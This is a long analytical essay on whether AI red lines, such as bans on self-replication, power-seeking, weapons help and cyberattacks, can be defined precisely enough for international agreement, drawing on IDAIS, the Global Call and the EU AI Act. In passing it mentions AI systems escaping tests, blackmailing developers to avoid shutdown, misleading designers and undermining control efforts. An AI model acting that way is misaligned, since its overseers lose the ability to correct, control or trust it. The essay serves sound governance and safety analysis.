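# Can scientists and diplomats agree on precise definitions of AI red lines?

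## What is an AI red line, and what would make its definition precise?

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that the ban's supporters consider unacceptable in all circumstances. The idea comes partly from arms control, where treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines outright instead of limiting how many a state may own. Proposed red lines for AI include bans on letting software make nuclear launch decisions and on systems that can copy themselves without permission.

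The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal to governments to agree on such prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, three organisations launched it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Call's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations among the first signatories. By July 2026 the list had passed 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

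The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. The appeal does not list any red lines. The organisers give examples in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the campaign's website, but add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that the definitions will have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They do not define that phrase, which most naturally means talks in which scientists supply technical findings and wording, and state representatives negotiate what is binding.

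The organisers' timetable is slower than the appeal's. In the FAQ they foresee, for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that launches them, so the talks would only be starting when the deadline falls. Even that now looks optimistic, because at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on states to begin discussions on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal and not an agreement, as the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out.

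### Uses and behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sorts its examples into two groups. Use-based lines limit what people or organisations may do with an AI system, such as delegating nuclear launch authority to it. Behaviour-based lines limit what the system itself does or is able to do. One example is a ban on developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate once people have lost meaningful control over them.

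Use-based and behaviour-based red lines can address the same subject. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance as an example. A use-based line forbids an operator to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even though the system is capable of it. A behaviour-based line requires the system never to track a user's neighbours, even when the user has a legitimate request about home security and tracking them would help.

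This distinction matters for definitions because the two kinds of line call for enforcement at different times. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues expect forbidden uses to be penalised after the fact, as with other rules on human conduct. For forbidden behaviours, they also consider design requirements that apply before release. A court can interpret a vague word in a use-based line when a case arises, but an engineer who must show in advance that a system will never behave in a certain way needs that behaviour defined beforehand.

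The division between behaviours and uses is not tidy in practice. The Call's organisers list a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents for cyberattacks as a limit on behaviours, although it is people who release agents. Their list of banned uses includes deploying systems whose powers of persuasion exceed "human expert levels", which depends on what the system can do. Whoever drafts the treaty text will have to decide, for each prohibition, whether it governs the actions of a person or a machine.

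### Five things a definition has to fix

A complete definition of an AI red line specifies which systems or activities the line covers, which event or level counts as crossing it, and who must obey it. The definition also names the test or observation used to decide whether a crossing has happened, which makes it an operational definition. It states the consequence too, because a government cannot judge what it is signing unless it knows whether a crossing leads to a report, a fine or a shutdown.

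The drink-driving limit is a familiar rule that has all five parts. The table compares it with the Call's example on self-replication, which would ban developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

| What the definition must fix | Drink-driving limit in many European countries | The Call's example on self-replication |
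|---|---|---|
| System or activity | Driving a motor vehicle on a public road | "AI systems", with no minimum size or ability |
| Event or level | 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood | Ability to replicate or "significantly" improve; no level for either |
| Test | Breath test at the roadside, then a more exact breath or blood test | None |
| Who must obey | The driver | Developers and deployers by implication; no word on states |
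| Consequence | Fine, loss of licence, sometimes prison | None in the line itself |

The drink-driving rule works because legislators set a measurable limit on alcohol concentration instead of trying to define drunkenness. Two police officers with calibrated instruments will reach the same verdict on the same driver. The limit is a somewhat arbitrary stand-in for danger. A driver at 0.49 is not meaningfully safer than one at 0.51, and some people drive badly well below the limit. The public has accepted these flaws for the sake of a rule that everyone can apply.

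The self-replication example has no such number, and its wording is vague, though the organisers offer it as an illustration and not as treaty text. "Replicating" could mean that a system copies its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to another machine. It could mean starting a second running copy on the same servers, which ordinary cloud software does whenever demand rises. Or it could mean setting up a copy that keeps itself running on computers the system's owner cannot reach. This last possibility worries people most and is by far the hardest to do. "Significantly improving" is even vaguer, because the organisers give no measure of improvement.

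The phrase about authorisation is also a problem because it describes an act, copying without permission, while the line bans an ability. A system that can copy itself when an engineer asks it to has the skill to do so unasked, and only its training or the security controls around it prevent this. On a strict reading, the line would cover any coding agent that can install software on a server. On a looser reading, it would cover only systems whose safeguards might fail, and the definition would then have to state how reliable those safeguards must be.

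Russell and his colleagues word the same line differently for the World Economic Forum: AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. Their version bans conduct rather than ability, so a system that could copy itself but never did would comply with it and violate the Call's. The two versions also need different tests. An inspector can check conduct by reading logs and investigating incidents. To check ability, a tester has to try to make the system copy itself, and if the attempt fails, the tester may not have tried hard enough. What the line covers can also change, because a model that cannot copy itself in a chat window may be able to once someone connects it to a command line. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, in a paper discussed below, assess whole systems, including their tools and interfaces.

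Officials' statements often name the event that would cross a red line but leave out the rest of the definition. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, calls this his most concrete line. It is clear as public speech, but it would be hard to apply as a definition. For example, if a system reached the internet through a connection its testers had left open by mistake, it would have left its test environment, but people could disagree about whether it had escaped.

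### Precision, verifiability and agreement

Filling all five gaps would make a line complete, but it might still be impossible to check, and states might still refuse to sign it. A line is precise if two readers with the same facts would decide a case the same way, verifiable if an outsider can establish those facts, and agreed if states accept it. Improving a line in one of these respects can weaken it in another.

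Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum say a good red line should have clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. They explain clarity as being "well-defined and measurable", which combines precision and verifiability, and a red line can have one without the other. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is fairly easy to understand, at least in its central cases, but no state is likely to let a foreign inspector read the software in its command centres.

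*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a practical method for making definitions precise. Drafters first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. A ban on "power-seeking" is a hard case, because a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is gaining resources, and so, in a sense, is one that answers persuasively. The essay offers a tentative definition of power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is clearer, but installing a useful piece of software might satisfy it, and "substantially" needs a numerical threshold. The essay also suggests a list of special cases, which is probably more promising. It describes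 self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is true of copying, but much less true of self-improvement, which both the essay and the Call include in the same red line.

The essay treats proof of compliance as a separate problem. It says developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a given line, because the models' internal workings are opaque. A low error rate on ordinary inputs also proves little, since people who want to defeat the safeguards search for weak points. The essay would still put the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators. An operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before switching on a plant, and may not run one if nobody knows how to meet that standard.

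There is a good case for that rule where the possible harm is irreversible, but it makes agreement harder. If current systems cannot meet the standard, a government that accepts it is agreeing to halt some of its most valuable companies, and will know this before signing. A government that wants neither to halt them nor to refuse to sign can ask for a softer test or a vaguer line.

Vague wording can help build a coalition, and the Call's organisers relied on it. They centred their message on losing meaningful human control rather than on human extinction, because most heads of state and organisations would have declined to sign a message about extinction. States differ more widely than the signatories of an appeal. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments may agree that AI poses certain risks but perceive those risks very differently, with the sharpest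 differences between developed and developing countries. Some of the disagreement is legal. Russell and his colleagues concede that countries do not protect the same groups against discrimination, so a line against "discriminatory actions" could be precise within each country and still mean different things in different countries.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The second part of a definition, the level at which the line is crossed, can be a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a state must act, for example by adding safeguards or stopping. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm.

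Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is a source of risk, not itself a risk. Harm also depends on who gets hold of the system, what they attempt and how well the targets defend themselves. One method they describe, by Murray and colleagues, breaks a threat into how often someone attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

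Suppose, hypothetically, that ten groups a year attempt a four-step attack, and each step independently succeeds half the time. Each attempt has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.63 a year. If an AI system raises the success rate of one step to 0.9, the expected number rises to about 1.13. If defenders then cut the success rate of another step to 0.1, it falls to about 0.23, lower than before the AI system arrived. A capability threshold would treat the last two cases alike because the system's ability is the same in both, but a risk threshold might not.

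Risk thresholds are therefore closer to what people care about, but they are much harder to apply. In Murray's method, a large share of the inputs are expert estimates, and a computer simulation turns the inputs into a range of possible damages. Two competent teams could get different ranges for the same system, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk. Risk was easier to estimate in older industries. Nuclear engineers, for example, could break a reactor accident down into component failures because they could list most of the failures in advance, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose system that works in open-ended settings.

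Capability thresholds can be tested, but their wording is often imprecise. Jackson and colleagues point to "meaningful uplift", a phrase from discussions of biological weapons. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task compared with the other tools available. They say the phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Some risk thresholds now include numbers. They summarise California's Senate Bill 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a numerical threshold for severity, but only the word "plausibly" indicates how probable the harm must be.

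Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are not automatically red lines. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines define red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, yet they also say that companies have started to implement such lines in their safety frameworks. Company thresholds are mostly conditional: once a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer must add safeguards and may then continue. A risk threshold tolerates any risk below the limit. A treaty could use either capability or risk to mark where a prohibition begins, but to ban the activity rather than regulate it, the treaty would have to drop the clause that lets a developer continue once safeguards are in place.

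### What scientists and diplomats each contribute

The drink-driving limit also shows how scientists and legislators divide the work. Researchers can measure how the risk of a crash rises with blood alcohol concentration, but it rises steadily, with no jump that marks the correct limit. Many European legislatures chose 0.5 grams per litre and most American states chose roughly 0.8, with much the same science available to both. Scientists could have told either group how many deaths to expect under its limit, but legislators had to decide how many deaths to accept for the sake of a convenient rule.

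For a red line against AI systems replicating themselves, scientists can say what "replicating" might mean technically, which of those meanings a test can detect, and how often the test will be wrong. They can also report that a proposed line has no workable test, which is useful to know before a conference. Diplomats settle what the evidence leaves open: where on the scale the prohibition starts, whether it covers military systems, whom it binds, and what happens to a party that violates it. They also know which words their governments can accept. The two groups need to work at the same time, because if negotiators change the wording to win a vote, they may leave the line without a test.

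The UN already has one body for the scientific work of defining red lines and another for the diplomatic work. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Call's organisers had proposed that the Panel publish a brief on technically clear and verifiable red lines and that the Dialogue turn such lines into an outcome document. Legal drafting would also be needed. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda for the field, lists legally precise treaty language among the work still to do.

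The organisers also point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where technical experts and state representatives already work together. It oversees the treaty banning these weapons, and in March 2026 it began to list the ways someone might misuse AI to make or use them. Because the treaty already bans the weapons, its experts have to define only what AI adds. No such treaty exists for self-replication or loss of control.

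## What have scientists agreed in their own dialogues?

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite a statement that Chinese and Western researchers signed in Beijing in March 2024 as evidence that scientists already agree on some red lines. The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk unofficially in the hope of informing their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have used the same format for talks on military AI. IDAIS participants sign as individuals and, unlike the UN's scientific panel, have no mandate from states.

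The scientists' first statement was general. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories warned that future systems might escape human control altogether and asked governments to create an international process to coordinate on advanced AI.

### The five Beijing lines

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines. The signatories say they will add more.

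| Red line | What the signatories want to rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without a person's explicit "approval and assistance", or build a new system of similar or greater ability | How to measure improvement or similar ability |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | How much is undue |
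| Weapons assistance | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much is substantial, and compared with which other tools |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | What counts as able, autonomous and serious |
| Deception | A system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | How often is consistently |

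The replication line is more exact than the Call's version in one respect, because the signatories count building an equally able new system as well as making an exact copy. It is also stricter, because on a literal reading, an agent that gets permission and then copies itself without further help still crosses the line by showing that it does not need a person's assistance. The deception line is vague because it depends on the other four, which are vague themselves. For example, a regulator can't judge whether a system has misled anyone about its ability to seek power "unduly" without first knowing whether it has that ability.

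The signatories knew that the list was unfinished. They asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and suggested meeting it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A proof is a much stricter standard than a test, because it covers all the behaviour it describes while a test covers only a sample, so a developer given the choice will use tests. The Beijing lines mainly supply one of the five parts that a definition needs, the event that counts as a crossing. The signatories proposed closing global markets to countries with weak rules, but they did not attach a consequence to each line.

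The signatory list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also includes, from China, the governance scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.ai. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement. The organisers do not name the officials or report that any of them promised anything.

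### One cyberattack, two verdicts

The red line on cyberattacks covers any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It looks like one of the clearer red lines, since people broadly agree on what a cyberattack is.

Suppose a laboratory tests a new coding agent with its safety refusals switched off. A tester points the agent at a replica of a mid-sized company's network and lets it work alone. In three runs out of ten, the agent breaks in and locks the payroll records, and the laboratory estimates that a real company would have lost $2 million. The public version refuses such requests. Whether the agent has crossed the Beijing line depends on how one reads three terms.

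| Term | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| "able to" | Succeeds at least once in a test without safeguards | Succeeds reliably in the version that customers can use |
| "autonomously" | No person carries out any step of the attack | No person chooses the target or starts the attack |
| "serious financial losses" | Serious for the victim | Serious for a national economy |

The laboratory has built a prohibited system under the broad readings but is far from building one under the narrow readings. Both sets of readings are reasonable. A regulator who expects criminals to steal the model or remove its safeguards will prefer the broad ones, while one who wants security firms to keep using such agents to test their clients' networks will prefer the narrow ones.

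The line applies only if a system meets all three conditions, so the agent does not cross it if even one term is read narrowly. Three terms with two readings each give eight combinations, and the agent crosses the line in only one of them. Two governments that disagree on just one term could therefore reach opposite verdicts. "Equivalent harm" is also hard to apply because the signatories give no way to compare a shut hospital with a sum of money.

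Real cases raise the same questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the misuse of its model for a "largely automated" set of cyberattacks in 2025. Whether "largely automated" means autonomous is open to dispute. The same document says that the ability to "substantially assist" malicious users in cyberattacks might count as an unacceptable risk. That threshold is much lower than Beijing's, although several of the Beijing signatories helped to steer the document.

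### Venice, Shanghai and London

The later IDAIS meetings added proposals for enforcing the red lines but did little to define them. In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds and verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In their statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as" the Beijing ones, whose wording they left unchanged. An international body could later set standards for verification methods, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

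The Venice meeting also included more people with government experience. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the statement, as did a senior executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency. The scientists presented the statement to policymakers on the second day.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. The signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. In the organisers' summary, the new lines apply to actions, whereas three of the five Beijing lines apply to abilities. The summary does not include a method for verifying the new lines.

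The Shanghai signatories also stated that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Sixteen months earlier, many of the same people had drawn a red line against systems that could consistently mislead their designers. Whether the evidence they cited in Shanghai shows that systems have crossed that line depends largely on the meaning of "consistently", which nobody had defined. A treaty inspector will not be able to tell whether a system has crossed a line if the people who drew it cannot readily tell.

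The Shanghai scientists again met senior Chinese officials and company executives. The dialogue took place alongside the World AI Conference, and Hinton also met privately with government officials during the visit, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter on the conference. Some of the Chinese signatories already worked close to the state, including two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. These contacts probably help Chinese officials take the subject seriously. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations. However, delegates can adopt the topics in these statements without accepting their wording.

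The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, turned to attacks by people using AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories urged states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on advanced models and build up their own capacity to evaluate these models. Governments could take these sensible precautions without agreeing on any red line.

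### The Global Call's workshops

The organisers of the Global Call have been running a second series of talks. Between October 2025 and spring 2026 they held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They say the participants included representatives of the European Union, UNESCO and seven national governments (the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark), as well as researchers from leading AI companies "in both the US and the East". Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on their list.

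The London workshop was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual conference, on 4 December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the hosts divided 76 experts from 16 countries into curated groups, each with a facilitator. Over several hours, the groups named AI risks that nobody should ever permit, then considered whether banning each would be politically feasible, measurable and clear. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Future Society's staff then transcribed and anonymised the discussions and identified the main points using a software platform.

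Some of the resulting lines are more specific than Beijing's. To prevent loss of control, participants discussed banning systems that update their own model weights while running, and denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them or to large financial services. An engineer can observe whether a program has changed its weights, which is an advantage over a ban on "power seeking". But a ban on such changes misses a system that trains a more capable successor, which the Beijing line covers. If it applied to all software, it would also prohibit a spam filter that learns from each message its user marks as junk.

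The report cautions that these lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". They are ideas that attracted notable support, and the report gives no vote counts. Participants more firmly supported having independent testers evaluate models before release. They also broadly agreed that gradually aligning existing laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. That is awkward for a campaign that wants an international agreement by the end of 2026.

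The scientists disagreed about definitions. On manipulation, they could not agree on what should count as "material" or how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several objected to the demand for proof, arguing that some harms will never be addressed if companies can insist on "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts. This is a serious objection to waiting for perfect definitions, since a company that dislikes a rule can always ask for a more precise one. It is a weaker reason to leave a prohibition vague, because the company could then argue that the prohibition does not apply to it.

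Participants saw no natural threshold for self-improvement. AI systems already help train other AI systems, and their contribution grows gradually. Any limit would therefore look arbitrary, like the drink-driving limit, but there would not be decades of accident statistics to support it.

### Agreement on domains and agreement on definitions

The Call's organisers say that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at all six workshops, and that this reveals potential convergence on what is unacceptable. The table compares these six domains with three other lists. The event summary is The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), which covers the whole Athens Roundtable.

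| Domain | IDAIS, Beijing | Global Call for AI Red Lines, six workshops | The Future Society, session report | The Future Society, event summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as three separate lines | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
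| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Control of critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights and justice | No | No | Yes | Not named |

The organisers' claim holds for the Athens session, where all six domains came up, along with two that the organisers don't list. The body of the session report has seven domains because it combines manipulation with children's safety, while its annex has eight. The event summary introduces its list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. Still, only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks appear in all four columns.

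The claim that the six groups named these domains independently is harder to accept. According to the session report, the Global Call directly informed the Athens discussion, and The Future Society helped to organise both. By then the Call had been public for more than two months and the risks it listed were familiar to anyone who worked in the field, so the groups would probably have named most of these domains whatever the organisers did.

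Even if scientists agreed on which domains need red lines, that would reveal little about whether they agree on definitions, because naming a domain does not settle which cases are prohibited. Weapons assistance is on every list, but its definitions differ. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, and the chatbot repeats what pharmacology textbooks say. The Beijing line would not cover this answer, because the answer does not substantially increase anyone's ability to design a weapon. The line that participants discussed in Athens forbids answers containing information that "can assist malicious actors" in developing such weapons. Taken literally, it could cover the chatbot's answer and much of undergraduate chemistry.

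The disagreement over loss of control may be about what the term means. DigiChina's *Forum*, a commentary on a speech by Xi Jinping, describes an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal. The essay suggests that the party leans towards a wide idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. On this view, people in a ministry that approves whatever its AI adviser recommends may already have lost control. A researcher who worries about systems pursuing goals of their own might find nothing wrong, since the adviser has done what its makers intended. Chinese and American delegates could therefore both sign a ban on "loss of control" and only discover years later that they understood the term differently.

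Researchers could test agreement on definitions directly by giving several groups the same test results and asking each group which systems had crossed the red line. Neither the Call's account of its workshops nor the Athens report describes such an exercise. It would be inexpensive, and drafters could use the disagreements to decide which words to fix first.

### Who was in the room

At a meeting beside the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre said the call for red lines represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Two co-founders of The Future Society had started that series of meetings, and both of the Call's lead organisers spoke on the red lines panel. People who think AI escaping human control is science fiction have little reason to attend such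 events. The opening question at the Athens session also presupposed that some risks are unacceptable.

The dialogues share many participants too. Eight of the 14 steering committee members for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and seven of those eight had also signed the Global Call. A government should therefore not count similar conclusions from all three groups as three separate findings.

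Selecting people who already accept that there is a problem also has advantages. They can get on with drafting, and participants such as Yao and Xue can get a hearing in Beijing that a random sample of computer scientists would not. Agreement becomes harder when the text reaches governments, which have different priorities. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

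### What the Singapore Consensus leaves to research

The Singapore Consensus is the broadest of the scientists' agreements, partly because its participants had to agree on less. The first edition followed a conference in April 2025, and the second came out in July 2026 after another conference in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and members of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. The writers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors agreed on a list of research priorities, and AI policy was outside the document's scope.

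One of those priorities is to develop "practical thresholds" for deciding when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk in a given use. Casper and Mindermann suggest that even rivals could gain from sharing carefully defined thresholds. They also say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, because a system might do worse than anything testers find. This is a problem for the Beijing scheme, which would require developers to show that their systems will not cross a line.

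Even with better tests, governments would still have to decide where to put the threshold. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists can determine which capabilities need testing and what evidence a developer should provide before deployment. But Dong calls it naive to think that verification can take the politics out of technology.

Loss of control is at an earlier stage. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They recommend measuring the abilities a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown or acquiring money and computing power, and how often it uses them. Experiments have found some of these abilities in particular settings, but they do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The document does not specify what combination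 of abilities, or what level of each, would be too much. Its note for policymakers lists "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" among the priorities, which the Beijing signatories had also asked for 28 months earlier. The note refers readers to the chapter on loss of control, but that chapter does not propose any red lines.

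## What have governments agreed, and where do they differ?

Governments have signed several texts that contain AI red lines or something close to them. The one with the most supporters is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", but doesn't define either term. The drafters also chose not to define AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology.

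China and the United Kingdom both accepted this wording. Chinese police operate one of the world's largest networks of public cameras, and UK police scan the faces of passers-by in shopping streets. Neither government has conceded that this is mass surveillance. The UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding, so no court has had to decide whether either practice counts as mass surveillance.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union came closer to the scientists' concerns at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, they named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: "meaningfully" helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.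 The ministers set no threshold for either ability, but they undertook to work on thresholds and have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

Companies promised more than the ministers did. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also from Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. If they could not keep a model's risks below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy it at all. This is a real prohibition, but each company sets its own threshold. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives expert help with any single step of making a pathogen, and another at a model that guides a beginner through every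 step. If both build a model that helps with two steps, the first company must stop but the second may release it, and both have kept their word. Two years later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) still described such thresholds as set by the developers themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

The shortest of these texts comes from Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. Its central case is the clearest of any of the texts, since it means that no software may order a launch. But if an AI system reads the radar data, concludes that missiles are on their way and recommends one response, and a president with six minutes to decide approves it, a person has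 made the decision using only what the system supplied. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had used broader language, requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, so a person would also have to oversee the radar analysis. The two leaders settled on narrower wording and announced no way of checking compliance.

| Text | What it rules out or warns against | What it leaves open | Force |
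|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Social scoring and mass surveillance | The meaning of both terms | Non-binding |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | All levels and tests | Political statement |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Models whose risks stay above an "intolerable" threshold | The threshold, which each company sets | Voluntary promise |
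| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear use without human control over the decision | How much of the decision people must control; any check | Political statement |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, 2024 | Eight uses, in its original form | Many borderline cases, which guidelines later addressed | Law, with fines |

### How the EU defined a ban on reading emotions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the only text in the table that a court can enforce. When it began to apply on 2 February 2025, it banned eight practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education. The ban on inferring emotions shows how much work it takes to turn a general prohibition into a usable definition.

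The article forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Most readers will understand the aim, but the wording leaves unclear whether tiredness counts as an emotion and whether a job applicant is in a workplace. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when a call centre, which is a workplace, uses AI to detect anger in customers, who don't work there.

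The European Commission answered these questions in guidelines of about 140 pages on all eight bans, published two days after the bans took effect. It split this ban into conditions that must all hold: someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens in a workplace or an educational institution, and no medical or safety reason applies. It then defined the terms one at a time. Workplaces include recruitment, so the ban protects job applicants. Emotions include anger, sadness and amusement, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Detecting that a person is smiling does not count as inferring an emotion, but classifying the person as happy does.

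The guidelines also contain many examples, often in pairs that differ in only one respect.

| Within the ban | Outside the ban | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their voices | A call centre tracks its customers' anger through their voices | Whose emotions the system infers |
| Software infers emotions from the way a person types | Software infers emotions from the words a person writes | Whether the system uses biometric data |
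| Exam software looks for signs of anxiety in students | Exam software follows where students are looking | Whether the system infers an emotion at all |
| An employer monitors staff for unhappiness | An employer monitors pilots or drivers for fatigue | Whether the state is emotional or physical |

The Commission read the exceptions narrowly. An employer cannot claim a medical purpose for monitoring general stress levels. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot cite theft to justify reading its cashiers' emotions.

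The Commission made the ban more precise by sorting cases until fewer doubtful ones remained, rather than by setting a number like the drink-driving limit. The essay on the OECD's website recommends sorting cases this way for AI red lines in general. Because the ban depends on what a system is for, the Commission also didn't need the measurement that makes capability thresholds so hard. A product marketed as detecting sadness is illegal whether it works well or badly. EU legislators gave the weak scientific basis of such products as one reason for the ban.

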